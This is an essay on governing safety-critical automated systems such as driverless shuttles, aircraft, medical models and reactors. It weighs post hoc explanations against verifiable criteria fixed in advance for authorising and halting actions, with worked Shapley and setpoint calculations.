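# Post hoc explanation and pre-set criteria for authorising and halting automated actions in safety-critical systems

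## What it means to authorise and to halt an automated action

Automated systems run metro trains without drivers, keep cars in their lanes and fly airliners through almost every phase of a flight. Many of these systems are safety-critical. *Assuring AI safety* (Kaas and Habli, 2024) applies that term to technology whose failure could kill people, wreck property or damage the environment. Someone has to decide when each such system may act without a person's approval and when it must stop. Authorising an automated action means permitting it under stated conditions, and halting it means ending it and leaving the machine in a state of acceptable risk.

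A hypothetical driverless shuttle approaches a pedestrian crossing at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). Its sensors confirm 30 m of clear road ahead, which it would cover in three seconds. Its image classifier, trained on many pictures of roads, scores the crossing "clear" at 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the shuttle drives on.

People can ask four questions about those three seconds. "May it proceed?" has to be asked before the shuttle enters the crossing, and the criteria for answering it have to be set before the shuttle leaves the depot. "When must it stop?" stays open during the whole approach, since a pedestrian can step off the kerb when the shuttle is 30 m away or 20 m away. A passenger, an insurer or an accident investigator may ask afterwards, "Why did it proceed?" and "Was that right?"

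Explaining why an automated system acted does not establish whether the action was right. Suppose engineers find that an automated shuttle's classifier scored a crossing clear because the tarmac was bright, and that it would have given the same score with a man in a pale coat standing there. This explains why the shuttle proceeded, but it was a bad basis for driving on, even though nobody was on the crossing and nobody was hurt. Or suppose the shuttle kept to every limit its designers set and hit a child who ran out from behind a van. To judge whether that was right, an inquiry needs a standard to hold the shuttle to, as well as an account of what happened in its software.

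### The terms

A *post hoc explanation* is an account of why a model gave a particular output, which either a separate method or the model itself produces after the output. For the shuttle, it might be a map of the pixels that did most to raise the score to 0.97. The explanation can still come before the action, because the model produces the score before the shuttle reaches the crossing, and in principle a remote operator could read an explanation in the seconds between. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper from a working group of French aerospace, rail and car engineers, describes uses both during operation and afterwards. A pilot may need an explanation in flight to understand what an automated co-pilot is doing and take over if necessary, and an engineer may need one after an accident to find the cause.

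A *pre-set criterion* is a condition on measurable quantities, fixed before operation, that determines whether an action may start or must stop. One candidate for the shuttle is that the confirmed clear distance must exceed its stopping distance, which engineers calculate from speed, reaction time and braking. Such a rule can serve as an *authorisation condition*, which must hold before an automated action may begin or continue. It can also supply a *halting threshold*, the value of a measured quantity at which the system must stop or move to its *safe state*. The safe state is the condition designers chose for the system to halt in because the risk there is acceptable. The authorisation and halting values can differ. A designer may require more clear road to start a crossing than to finish one, because a shuttle that brakes halfway across can be worse off than one that finishes crossing.

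Some criteria concern the surroundings more than the action. The *operational design domain* is the stated set of operating conditions, such as weather, speed and location, for which engineers designed a system. In 2020, the UN Economic Commission for Europe set a narrow domain for automated lane keeping. Its rules, as Delseny and colleagues recount, limited the function to roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic, and to speeds of no more than 60 km/h. An inspector can check each limit with a map or a speedometer. A vehicle approaching a pedestrian crossing would be outside the domain at any speed.

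The shuttle's image classifier is a *learned component*, a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. A *runtime monitor* is a separate component that checks pre-set criteria during operation and can block or replace an action. On the shuttle, it would compare the 30 m with the stopping distance and apply the brakes if the 30 m were too short, regardless of the 0.97. In one design that Delseny and colleagues describe, a decision block watches a neural network that controls a machine and, when it detects an error, switches control to a simpler program that performs less well but has much stronger assurance. The monitor's protection is independent of the classifier only if its inputs are too. If the same classifier also produced the 30 m figure, its mistakes would carry over into the monitor's check.

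A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The shuttle's safety case would use brake tests, surveys of the crossings on its route, records of the classifier's errors and trials of the monitor to argue that the shuttle may carry passengers on that route. A safety case can contain many pre-set criteria but is not itself one. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the global regulation on automated driving that a UN working party approved in January 2026 rests on a safety case and sets no single bright-line measure of performance.

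### What "verifiable" requires

A criterion is fully verifiable when an independent party can check both that it is adequate and that the system meets it. Engineers often use the term for only the second check. Delseny and colleagues, adapting an aviation standard, define verifiability as the ability to evaluate an implementation and determine that it meets its requirements. A system can pass this evaluation even if its requirements are too weak.

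Kaas and Habli separate the two checks with the example of a lift. One person claims that the lift is safe enough because its steel cables can bear a hundred times the heaviest load. That is a claim about the world, and engineers can test whether the cables are that strong. Another person objects that a lift is not safe enough unless its cables can bear a thousand times the load. Testing the cables cannot settle her objection, because she disputes the threshold, not the measurement. Kaas and Habli point out that somebody has already made the value judgement, by setting the threshold, before an engineer declares the lift safe enough. They concede that the distinction is less clear in practice, since two assessors can disagree on whether the same test results suffice.

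The shuttle's score of 0.97 shows why the difference matters. If its operator adopts the rule "proceed if the score exceeds 0.95", an auditor can easily check obedience by comparing the logged score with 0.95, but that does not establish whether the rule is adequate. A score of 0.97 does not mean a 97 per cent chance that the crossing is clear unless somebody has tested such scores against what was really on crossings of this kind. Even a well-measured error rate is of little use without knowing how often the vehicle meets an obstacle. Delseny and colleagues give the example of a detector that misses one obstacle in a thousand. It fails 0.06 times per hour of driving in a city, where it meets an obstacle every minute, and 0.001 times per hour in the countryside, where it meets one every hour. The detector is therefore sixty times more dangerous per hour in the city, but an auditor who only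 compared scores with 0.95 would pass it in both places.

Some industries have long required independent assessment. European railways require an independent assessment of a system and its safety case before an authority will consider approving it. The assessor needs access to the development records and test evidence as well as the finished product, a property that Delseny and colleagues list separately as auditability.

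### Why learned components made the question pressing

In conventional safety-critical software, engineers start with what the whole vehicle or aircraft must do, break that into requirements for each system and then each component, and continue until the requirements are detailed enough to program from. An assessor can trace code back through these levels to the written requirement it serves, and can question any line that serves none.

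Training breaks that chain. The behaviour of the shuttle's classifier depends on millions of numbers that an optimisation procedure adjusted to fit example images, and no single number corresponds to a requirement in the specification. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warned that the behaviour of such systems may be hard to describe fully by passing requirements down from level to level, and that it cannot be separated from the data and the learning process behind it. Some learned models avoid this problem. A decision tree sorts its input through a series of explicit tests, so people can inspect its whole procedure, and Delseny and colleagues observe that programmers can use those tests as detailed requirements. Neural networks, on which most camera-based perception depends, have no comparable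 tests to inspect.

The first step in the chain, writing down what the component is for, is also difficult. Delseny and colleagues use "pedestrian" as an example. A dictionary defines it as "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing the word with "person" fixes that, but the dictionary defines "person" as "human", which doesn't help a programmer working with a grid of pixels. Delseny and colleagues grant that every non-mathematical definition has this problem to some degree. It is worse here because engineers turn to machine learning for exactly those tasks where the concept in the specification is far removed from the sensor data. Delseny and colleagues conclude that the training data has to count as part of the specification, and must then meet the same standards as a written specification, including completeness and consistency.

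The shuttle's engineers can write a rule that everyone will agree with, such as "do not enter the crossing unless it is clear", but they cannot point to the part of the classifier that implements it.

### Stopping is an action too

A machine can halt safely by ceasing to act only if it is safe when stopped. A train usually is. On a line with working signals, the signals hold other trains back, the passengers can wait, and designers can arrange for almost any fault to end with the brakes on. A fire in a tunnel is the standard exception. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state, because it must keep moving to stay up. The nearest thing to a stop is a landing, which may be hours away and requires a long series of correct actions. Switching off a faulty automatic function in the air therefore passes control to something else, today usually the pilot, whom Delseny and colleagues describe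 as the last resort in an abnormal situation.

A machine that can safely stop anywhere may need only two redundant channels, while one that has to keep going needs a third or some other backup. When two channels that should compute the same result disagree, the system can detect an error but not identify the faulty channel, so it can go to its safe state. With three channels, the majority can outvote the faulty one and the system can carry on. Delseny and colleagues warn that learned components make either arrangement harder to trust, because it is difficult to show that separately trained models will not fail on the same inputs.

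Road vehicles fall somewhere between trains and aircraft in how safely they can stop. Engineers call a road vehicle's safe state a "minimal risk condition". *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of collision or other loss when a trip cannot continue. The cause may be a breakdown, a failure of the driving system, a departure from the operational design domain or a human driver who ignores a request to take over. The right way to stop depends on the place and the fault. Connected Automated Driving's *Minimal risk condition* suggests that a car with a minor sensor fault on a motorway may do best to move to the hard shoulder and slow gently, while a low-speed urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser range sensor) might have to halt on the spot.

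Halting the shuttle at the crossing immediately can also be dangerous. Hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor, a van close behind may not stop in time, and a shuttle stopped across the road can hold up an ambulance. UN drafting notes collected by the regulation tracker GlobalAutoRegs allow a vehicle to reach its "minimal risk condition" by stopping in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking spot. A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term ambiguous; roughly, it covers both where the vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE International, the engineering association behind the widely used levels of driving automation, noted in April 2026 that the UN text did not require manufacturers to report a vehicle that reached its minimal risk condition in an unsafe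 place, or define what an unsafe place was.

A system that can drive cannot necessarily stop well. Connected Automated Driving's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024) treats the two as distinct functions, and a system that can do all the driving within its domain may still depend on a person when something fails. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) describes a case in which that person does not respond and the car resorts to a cruder measure, such as stopping in its lane. One remedy is to plan several safe states in advance and rank them, which *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* argues for because systems degrade in many different ways. A shuttle that has lost one of several cameras might drive slowly to the next bay, while one that has lost its forward lidar would stop where it is.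 Each safe state then needs its own halting threshold and its own evidence that the stop is less dangerous than driving on.

People disagree about how to govern automated actions in safety-critical systems. Some favour post hoc explanations of why a system gave its outputs, so that people can judge, contest and correct what it does. Others demand verifiable criteria, fixed before the system runs, for when it may act and when it must stop.

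## The case for explaining decisions after they are made

The established ways of assuring safety-critical software are hard to apply to machine learning when there is no clear, pre-defined specification to assess the model against (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021, *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*). Supporters of post hoc explanation argue that assessors without a complete specification should at least find out what drives the model's outputs and ask whether an expert would accept those grounds.

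### How the methods work

The most popular post hoc explanations are feature attributions, which give each input a share of the credit for an output. Many use Shapley values, a method from 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. In *Artificial intelligence explainability*, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) describe how the method is adapted to models by treating the inputs as the players and the output as the winnings.

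Suppose the shuttle's classifier combines a camera image with a lidar scan. It scores the crossing "clear" at 0.50 with neither input, 0.80 with the camera alone, 0.70 with the lidar alone, and 0.97 with both. A network usually cannot run with an input missing, so engineers substitute a neutral one, such as a black image. An input's Shapley value is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over every possible order of adding the inputs.

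| Order of arrival | Camera adds | Lidar adds |
|---|---|---|
| Camera, then lidar | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 | 0.97 − 0.80 = 0.17 |
| Lidar, then camera | 0.97 − 0.70 = 0.27 | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.285 | 0.185 |

The camera gets 0.285 and the lidar 0.185. Together they account for the whole rise of 0.47, from 0.50 to 0.97. For a model with n inputs, the value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

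The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's score when it receives only the inputs in S. With two inputs, both weights are one half, which gives the averages in the table.

The number of sets doubles with every added input, so two inputs need four scores and twenty need more than a million. The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical, and engineers use estimates instead. The widely used package SHAP can estimate the values by fitting a weighted linear regression. LIME, an older method, makes many small changes to the inputs for one case, records the model's scores, and fits a simple model that approximates the complex one for similar cases.

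The camera's 0.285 is a share of the score, and it would be the same if the classifier had missed a pedestrian but still produced these four numbers. The share also depends on the neutral substitute, so replacing the black image with a photograph of an empty road could change the scores and therefore the shares.

Saliency maps do a similar job for images. The software calculates how sensitive the score is to a small change in each pixel, then highlights the pixels with the largest effect. Other methods cover one part of the image at a time and measure how the score changes. A map for the shuttle would reassure an engineer if it highlighted the kerb and the white stripes, but not if it highlighted a patch of bright tarmac.

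To produce a counterfactual explanation, software searches for the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. In an example from *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024), researchers edited a pedestrian out of a street scene and the driving model's output changed from "Stop" to "Go", so the pedestrian was the reason for stopping.

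Counterfactuals come closest of these methods to giving a threshold. Suppose the shuttle's rule is to proceed when the score exceeds 0.95. A counterfactual might be that if the lidar had picked up 12 per cent fewer points from the far kerb, the score would have dropped to 0.95 and the shuttle would have braked. This gives a value of a measured quantity at which the decision changes. However, that value holds for one scene with everything else fixed, and it shows when the shuttle would brake, which may not be when it should. It also depends on how the "smallest" change is measured. McDermid and colleagues describe the choice of measure as an open research question, and two reasonable measures can give different counterfactuals for the same decision.

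### What people use explanations for

Developers use explanations to find faults that do not show up in test scores. McDermid and colleagues give an example from intensive care, where doctors must decide when to take a patient off a mechanical ventilator. The researchers trained two neural networks on 1,839 patient admissions to predict whether a patient would be ready within the next hour, and tested them on another 231. One, a convolutional network, was right 86.5 per cent of the time and the other 87.1 per cent. Both scored 0.93 to 0.94 on a common measure of how well a model separates two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the test results would give a hospital little reason to prefer either network.

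The researchers then applied DeepLIFT, an attribution method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a neutral reference input. The convolutional network gave almost no weight to ethnicity, gender or age, while the other network gave noticeable weight to age and gender. The convolutional network also relied more on the depth of the patient's breaths and the ventilator's mode of operation, which clinicians would normally consider. McDermid and colleagues conclude that performance figures alone are not enough to judge whether a model is suitable for a safety-critical task. They also warn against calling the convolutional network less biased, because a model that ignores protected characteristics can still discriminate. A regulator can draw good questions from the comparison. The convolutional network's reasons look more sensible, but it was slightly less accurate, and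 the comparison does not show that it would harm fewer patients.

Developers also use attributions to simplify a model. In an experiment that Atakishiyev and colleagues recount, researchers calculated Shapley estimates for a system that had learned to follow the car ahead by slowing down, holding its speed or speeding up. Three of its five inputs had most of the influence on its decisions: the gap between the cars and the forward speed of each. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that engineers could drop the other two inputs, both velocities. That may be risky, since an input that hardly matters on average could matter a great deal when another car cuts in.

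Operators can use an explanation to judge a single output before acting on it. A clinician who sees that a prediction rests on an implausible blood reading can disregard the prediction. Atakishiyev and colleagues apply the idea to cars. They cite a test in which researchers at the security company McAfee put a black sticker on a 35 mph sign, and a Tesla Model S read the sign as 85 mph and accelerated. They argue that a passenger might have pressed an emergency stop button if the dashboard had shown that the limit was 85 mph and the car was speeding up.

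Such a message only reports what the car has perceived, so it needs no special method and almost no time. An attribution takes longer. McDermid and colleagues needed one to two minutes on a modest computer to produce their DeepLIFT charts, but the shuttle reaches its crossing in three seconds. Faster hardware would shorten the calculation, but somebody would still have to read the result. McDermid and colleagues doubt that explanations during driving would help drivers, and experiments on operators in other settings have given mixed results.

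A fluent explanation can also be false. Atakishiyev and colleagues tested a video question-answering model on six short driving videos. It correctly answered ordinary questions about three of them. When asked why a car was turning left, although the car was turning right, the model cited an oncoming vehicle that did not exist. For a car that drove through a red light, it answered that the light had turned green. The model received only the video and had no access to the car's control system, so its explanations could at best be plausible. Six hand-picked scenes cannot establish an error rate, but a passenger who believed the answer about the green light would have had no reason to intervene.

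Accident investigators have more time. Atakishiyev and colleagues discuss the "Molly problem", in which an empty self-driving car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone, with no witnesses. In a survey of 296 people about this case, 97 per cent expected the car's software to be aware of the collision and 94 per cent expected it to stop the car. Atakishiyev and colleagues want a log that pairs each action with an explanation, so that investigators can work through the moments before, during and after impact. Investigators could then check whether the car kept to the speed limit, detected Molly, stopped and called the emergency services.

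Investigators could answer most of these questions from an ordinary recording of speeds, detections and brake commands. An explanation becomes useful if the recording shows that the car never detected her. If the operator has kept the images and the exact version of the model, investigators can then run an attribution method on the images to look for the cause. If it was her pale coat against a bright road, engineers know what to fix and which other vehicles have the same fault.

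People affected by a decision may want to contest it. McDermid and colleagues cite COMPAS, an American system that predicted whether offenders would reoffend and often wrongly gave Black defendants high risk scores. They add that data protection law can require an explanation for someone who challenges an automated prediction about them. In intensive care, a model might rate a patient as unready to breathe unaided. The patient's family could contest that rating if an explanation showed that it relied on an out-of-date reading, but the word "unready" alone gives them nothing specific to challenge. Supporters of explanation have a strong case here, because a limit fixed in advance does not show which of a patient's readings counted against them.

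### Matching the explanation to the person who needs it

McDermid and colleagues turned these uses into a guide to who needs which explanations. They list six purposes: clarity, compliance with rules, confidence in an output, consent and control, challenge, and continual improvement. They then match stakeholders with purposes, times and possible methods. The table below summarises part of the guide.

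| Who needs the explanation | Purpose | When | Candidate methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator approving a system | Confidence, compliance | Before deployment | Methods that describe the whole model |
| Accident investigator | Clarity, compliance, improvement | After the incident | Shapley estimates and counterfactuals, plus methods for the whole model |
| Clinician or other expert user | Confidence, consent and control, challenge | With the output | Counterfactuals, simple interpretable models |
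| Driver or other end user | Challenge, consent and control | With the output | Shapley estimates, DeepLIFT, simple interpretable models |
| Patient or other affected person | Challenge | With the output, sometimes later | Shapley estimates, DeepLIFT, simple interpretable models |

A regulator deciding whether to authorise a system needs to know how it behaves across all the cases it will handle. The candidate methods McDermid and colleagues give for this purpose include using simple interpretable models, finding small input changes that make a model go wrong, and identifying the training examples that influenced it most. They give the regulator no methods for explaining individual outputs. Those explanations help the people who use a system, investigate it or are affected by its results.

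McDermid and colleagues also see explanations as a form of safety evidence. They think it unlikely that checks on machine learning will ever be as rigorous as those on conventional software, and they suggest that explanations may in time fill some of the gap. Automation transfers decisions from people to machines, and they see showing how the machine decides as one way to gain confidence that the transfer is sound. Before deployment, explanations could support the safety case's claims about the choice of model and data. After deployment, explanations of critical outputs could help engineers update the safety case when the system behaves differently from what they assumed.

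McDermid and colleagues accept that explaining an output does not justify it. The ventilator network gives weight to the depth of a patient's breaths because doing so produced accurate results in training. The people who chose the data and measures of success used in training still have to justify those choices.

### Whether an explanation has to be faithful

Critics object that post hoc explanations are unfaithful: they do not reflect what actually produced the output. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) sets out the criticisms before answering them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that an explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model completely would be the model, making the original unnecessary. Other critics call such explanations "fool's gold" that gives users only a feeling of understanding.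 A saliency map shows which parts of an image a network relies on, but not how it uses them. Some experiments have found that people trust a system about as much with empty explanations as with informative ones, and that explanations can make people defer to the system more.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations are approximations but argue that they are still useful. They compare these explanations to scientific idealisations, which are literally false but help people understand the world. They also cite an experiment in which post hoc explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its input changed. A doctor who can make such predictions understands something about the system, even if the explanation leaves out most of its workings.

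They also cite a 2024 study in which radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions on chest X-rays with saliency maps than with the system's output alone. The specialists with explanations were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that other studies have found the opposite and that researchers do not yet know when explanations help. To limit over-reliance, they suggest making users record their own judgement first or wait 30 seconds for the system's recommendation. That delay is workable in radiology but too long for a remote operator watching the shuttle.

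Their most general argument is that critics apply a double standard. Human experts also give reasons that differ from the process that produced their judgements, and these explanations can be biased and breed overconfidence, yet hospitals rely on them. This is a fair reply to anyone who would ban explanations for being imperfect, but it is a weaker reason to rely on explanations for safety, because hospitals can also judge doctors by their training, examinations and record. Hatherley and colleagues accept much of this. They want explanations to come with information about the system's reliability, training data and known weak points, and they want the system closely monitored once it is in use. *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* (2024) similarly pairs post hoc explanations with a system that has already passed tests on past and new cases.

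Faithfulness matters more when people use an explanation to predict what a system will do next. Hatherley and colleagues describe a manager who cites lack of budget when he rejects a proposal, though his real worry is his own position. Lack of budget may be a good reason to reject it, but he would still say no if the money arrived, so his stated reason is a poor guide to his behaviour. Similarly, an unfaithful explanation may usefully prompt a clinician to look again at an X-ray, but an engineer who used one to predict when the shuttle would brake could be badly wrong.

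### Writing explanations into safety documents

The most detailed plan for using explanations as safety evidence is in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025), which concerns Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Two NHS standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it, require a hazard log, a safety case and monitoring in use. Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, argues that the standards assume software that always gives the same output for the same input, and do not specify what evidence of a learned model's reasoning should look like. Gigiu proposes adding explanations to the existing documents at five points: identifying hazards, validating the model, evaluating it with clinicians, justifying its release, and monitoring it in use.

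He illustrates the plan with a simulated system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Shapley estimates averaged over many cases show that the model relies heavily on age and white blood cell count and gives too little weight to breathing rate and lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen), so it might miss patients with unusual symptoms. The safety team enters this in the hazard log, developers add data and retrain the model, and new explanations show a better balance, which is recorded in the safety case. Once the system is in use, the team periodically checks whether the model has begun to rely on different inputs.

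This is a sensible way to turn a suspicion about a model into a recorded hazard that somebody has to deal with. But the example is invented, and Gigiu acknowledges that nobody has tested the plan in a working NHS setting. A better balance of inputs is also only indirect evidence of safety, because the team would still have to count missed patients to show that the retrained model misses fewer of them.

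Gigiu calls explainability an active safety control, but he also treats what it provides as supporting evidence, to be used alongside tests of performance, bias and safety. The supporting role fits his plan better, because an entry in a hazard log does not stop a faulty alert from reaching a ward. The plan comes closest to halting anything in its monitoring for change, where Gigiu wants hospitals to set thresholds for how far the model's behaviour may drift before they review it. Those thresholds would be pre-set criteria, but he does not propose values for them.

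### What certification specialists expect

For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 specialists who might have to use such evidence. The interviewees came from Germany, Austria and Switzerland and knew about both explanation methods and certification. The interviews took place between January and March 2024. Several specialists had used explanations successfully. Explanations had exposed errors in an image model in one project and revealed bias in a text-processing system in another. In a third, the method picked out new groupings in the data that subject experts found sensible.

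The specialists expected much less from explanations in certification. Eight predicted a medium impact, three a low one and three something between low and medium. Only one predicted an impact above medium. Almost all agreed that nobody can truly measure explainability, which makes it hard to set a pass mark. Some methods give different results on repeated runs, and two methods can explain the same output differently with no way to tell which is right. One specialist said explanations would matter for certification only once they came with guarantees.

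Two interviewees raised a problem with the certification process. Certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard and generally assume it is correct. That is usually reasonable for a brake test, but an explanation can be wrong even when the manufacturer is honest, and a dishonest manufacturer can produce almost any explanation it likes. Either manufacturers would have to guarantee that their explanations are correct, which Fresz and colleagues think is hardly possible at present, or certifiers would have to learn to check how the explanations were made.

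The sample was small and selective, with fifteen people from the researchers' own professional networks, and the interviews are more than two years old. They are still informative because most of the interviewees worked on explanation methods or knew them well and had reason to think highly of them. The more hopeful interviewees argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so a method that finds defects should play a part even if nobody can score it. They wanted explanations to be one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has a given property).

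### What supporters claim about authorising and halting

Supporters claim that explanations can help people decide whether to authorise a system, mainly by giving them reasons to refuse. If an explanation shows that the shuttle's classifier relies on bright tarmac, the operator should not put the shuttle on the road, however well the classifier did in tests. But a reassuring explanation is not enough to justify authorisation. A classifier that relies on the kerb and the stripes may still miss a pedestrian, which is why McDermid, Gigiu, Hatherley and their co-authors all ask for other evidence as well.

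Explanations can also provide measurements to test against a pre-set criterion. Fresz and colleagues note that ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, recommends checking that a model's decisions rest on relevant data, and that engineers can make this a pass-or-fail test. The shuttle's engineers might reject any classifier if more than a tenth of the pixels highlighted by its explanations in test images lie outside the crossing. They would have to choose that threshold themselves and show that classifiers that pass are safer than those that fail.

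Supporters claim less about halting. Atakishiyev and colleagues hope that live explanations will prompt a passenger to press the stop button, and Gigiu expects a change in explanations to prompt a review. In both cases a person has to decide what is serious enough to stop for, and then stop it. McDermid and colleagues suggest that when a machine acts faster than people can read, designers might reasonably choose a more powerful model and keep explanations for investigating incidents. None of them proposes using an explanation of a single decision to set the distance at which a shuttle must brake.

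## The case for fixing the conditions in advance

Supporters of pre-set criteria point out that somebody has to choose the braking distance before the shuttle leaves the depot, and they argue that an inquiry should be able to find out who chose it and why. Their case rests partly on what it takes to permit a dangerous action, and partly on methods that reactor designers and aircraft engineers have used for decades.

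### Explanation, justification and authorisation

An *explanation* of an action identifies what produced it. A *justification* gives reasons to think the action is right by some standard. An *authorisation* is permission, usually with conditions, given before the action by a person or body entitled to give it.

An action can have an explanation, a justification or an authorisation without having the others. If the shuttle crosses because bright tarmac raised its classifier's score, engineers have an explanation but no justification. If a remote operator sends the shuttle down an unapproved road to get a passenger with a heart attack to hospital, he may have an excellent justification but no authorisation. If the operator sets the speed limit carelessly high, a shuttle that keeps to it is authorised to travel at a speed nobody can justify.

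Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) base an argument in *Justifiability and AI* on the difference between explaining and justifying. They borrow a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because he knows that the blood service will test it and tell him the result. That fully explains what he did but doesn't justify it, because he could have had the same test at his doctor's without putting anyone else at risk.

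Babic and Cohen are among the critics who have called post hoc explanations "fool's gold", the charge that Hatherley and colleagues answered. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu now argue that post hoc methods are supposed to provide a motivating reason but do not. They argue that these methods do not provide a normative reason either, because a program that fits a simple approximation to a complex model is not tracking moral considerations. They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

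Babic and colleagues take their best evidence from medicine. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain. People trust drugs because of clinical trials and because they trust the regulators that approve them. The maximum daily dose on the packet is also a pre-set criterion, and a patient can keep to it without knowing how the drug works. Understanding can also destroy trust, as it would with a program that Babic and colleagues imagine for allocating donated organs. The program is simple and transparent and weighs all the right factors, but it also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car.

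They also compare reviewing an automated decision to hearing an appeal. An American appeals judge generally asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, without investigating her actual motives. Their footnote makes an exception for a trial judge who took a bribe. This exception matters more for machines than they suggest, because an explanation showing that a classifier relies on bright tarmac is, like news of the bribe, a reason to withdraw permission, however good the result.

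Babic and colleagues say that justifications generally come after the decision, as an appeal does. That works for a place in a hospital queue, which the hospital can change, but nobody can reverse a collision. People who choose a standard after seeing the results can also make it fit them, and one of the paper's own examples points towards fixing the standard beforehand. A hospital facing a flu outbreak commits itself to treating the sickest patients first, discovers that it has treated far more white patients than Black ones, and switches to treating the poorest. The final numbers may look balanced, but Babic and colleagues think the process may still be objectionable because the hospital changed its rationale halfway.

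Automated trading systems make so many predictions so fast that nobody could sensibly expect a justification for each one. The same is true of a shuttle's driving software, which may issue many commands a second. If people cannot justify each command, they have to justify the rule that limits them all, and they can do that without time pressure before the shuttle runs.

The flu example also supports checking afterwards. A hospital using the seemingly fair rule of "sickest first" might refuse Black patients more often because its measure of sickness misses their illness. It would discover this only by checking whom it had treated. A criterion fixed in advance still needs someone to review its results, with the authority to change it for the next run.

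Wood, a philosopher who writes on military technology, reaches a similar view of explanations by a different argument. The International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Department of Defense have both listed explainability as a factor in the responsible use of autonomous weapons. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, replies that explanations mainly help the engineers who design such systems and find their faults. They have no value while a weapon operates without human oversight, since nobody is there to read them. Producing them before the mission doesn't solve the problem, because nobody knows which objects the weapon will meet, from what angle or in what light. A list of possible explanations would therefore be either too long to use or too short to be representative.

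Wood thinks soldiers need to be able to predict what the machine will do. Ships have long carried guns that pick out incoming missiles mainly by speed and heading, and a crew that knows when such a gun works and when it fails does not need an account of each shot. He also discusses a drone sent to map a network of tunnels. Its operators do not know the tunnels, so they cannot know which way it will turn, but they can know what it will do in a particular situation. Pre-set criteria take this conditional form. An operator can know that the shuttle will brake if the confirmed clear road is shorter than a stated distance, without foreseeing everything that will happen on its route.

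Wood proposes dedicated handlers for opaque systems, not pre-set criteria. Each handler would train with one machine and learn its habits, as a soldier does with an assault dog. A good handler may well notice trouble that no written rule covers. But an independent assessor would find it hard to inspect what a handler knows, and that knowledge is lost when the handler changes jobs. An operator with two hundred shuttles also needs a method that works for all of them and for whoever is on duty.

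### How engineers derive a halting threshold

Nuclear power plants run under both authorisation conditions and halting thresholds. The authorisation conditions, which American regulations call "limiting conditions for operation", are the lowest levels of equipment performance at which a plant may run safely. When a reactor no longer meets one, its operator must shut it down or take an approved remedial step. The regulations also require halting thresholds, which are settings for automatic protective devices. Engineers must choose each setting so that the device corrects an abnormal situation before the reactor exceeds a safety limit.

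The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) gives an accepted way to derive such settings. Companies may use another method if they can show that it meets the regulations.

The derivation starts from the harm to be prevented. A safety limit protects the physical barriers that keep radioactivity in. Analysts then calculate an *analytical limit*, a value of pressure, temperature or some other quantity. If protective action starts before the plant passes that value, the safety limit will hold. Engineers place the *setpoint*, the value at which the instrument should trigger the action, short of the analytical limit to allow for instrument error.

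The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft guidance *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014) distinguishes the setpoint, a number that engineers choose, from the "trippoint", the true pressure at the moment the instrument trips. The trippoint varies from one trip to the next because of measurement error, and nobody can know it exactly. Engineers have to choose the setpoint so that the trippoint will almost always fall on the safe side of the analytical limit.

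Suppose a vessel has an analytical limit of 100 bar. Its pressure instrument has independent random errors of 1.0 bar from the sensor, 1.5 bar from drift between calibrations and 0.8 bar from changes in room temperature. It also has a bias that can make it read consistently low by 0.5 bar.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combine the independent random errors | √(1.0² + 1.5² + 0.8²) | 1.97 bar |
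| Add the bias in full | 1.97 + 0.5 | 2.47 bar |
| Subtract from the analytical limit | 100 − 2.47 | 97.5 bar |

The trip must therefore be no higher than 97.5 bar. The first row uses the root sum of squares, which gives less than the plain total of 3.3 bar because independent errors rarely all reach their extremes in the same direction at once. The bias is added in full because it always acts in the same direction. Adding all four figures directly would give 3.8 bar and a trip at 96.2 bar, which would be safer but would cause more unnecessary shutdowns.

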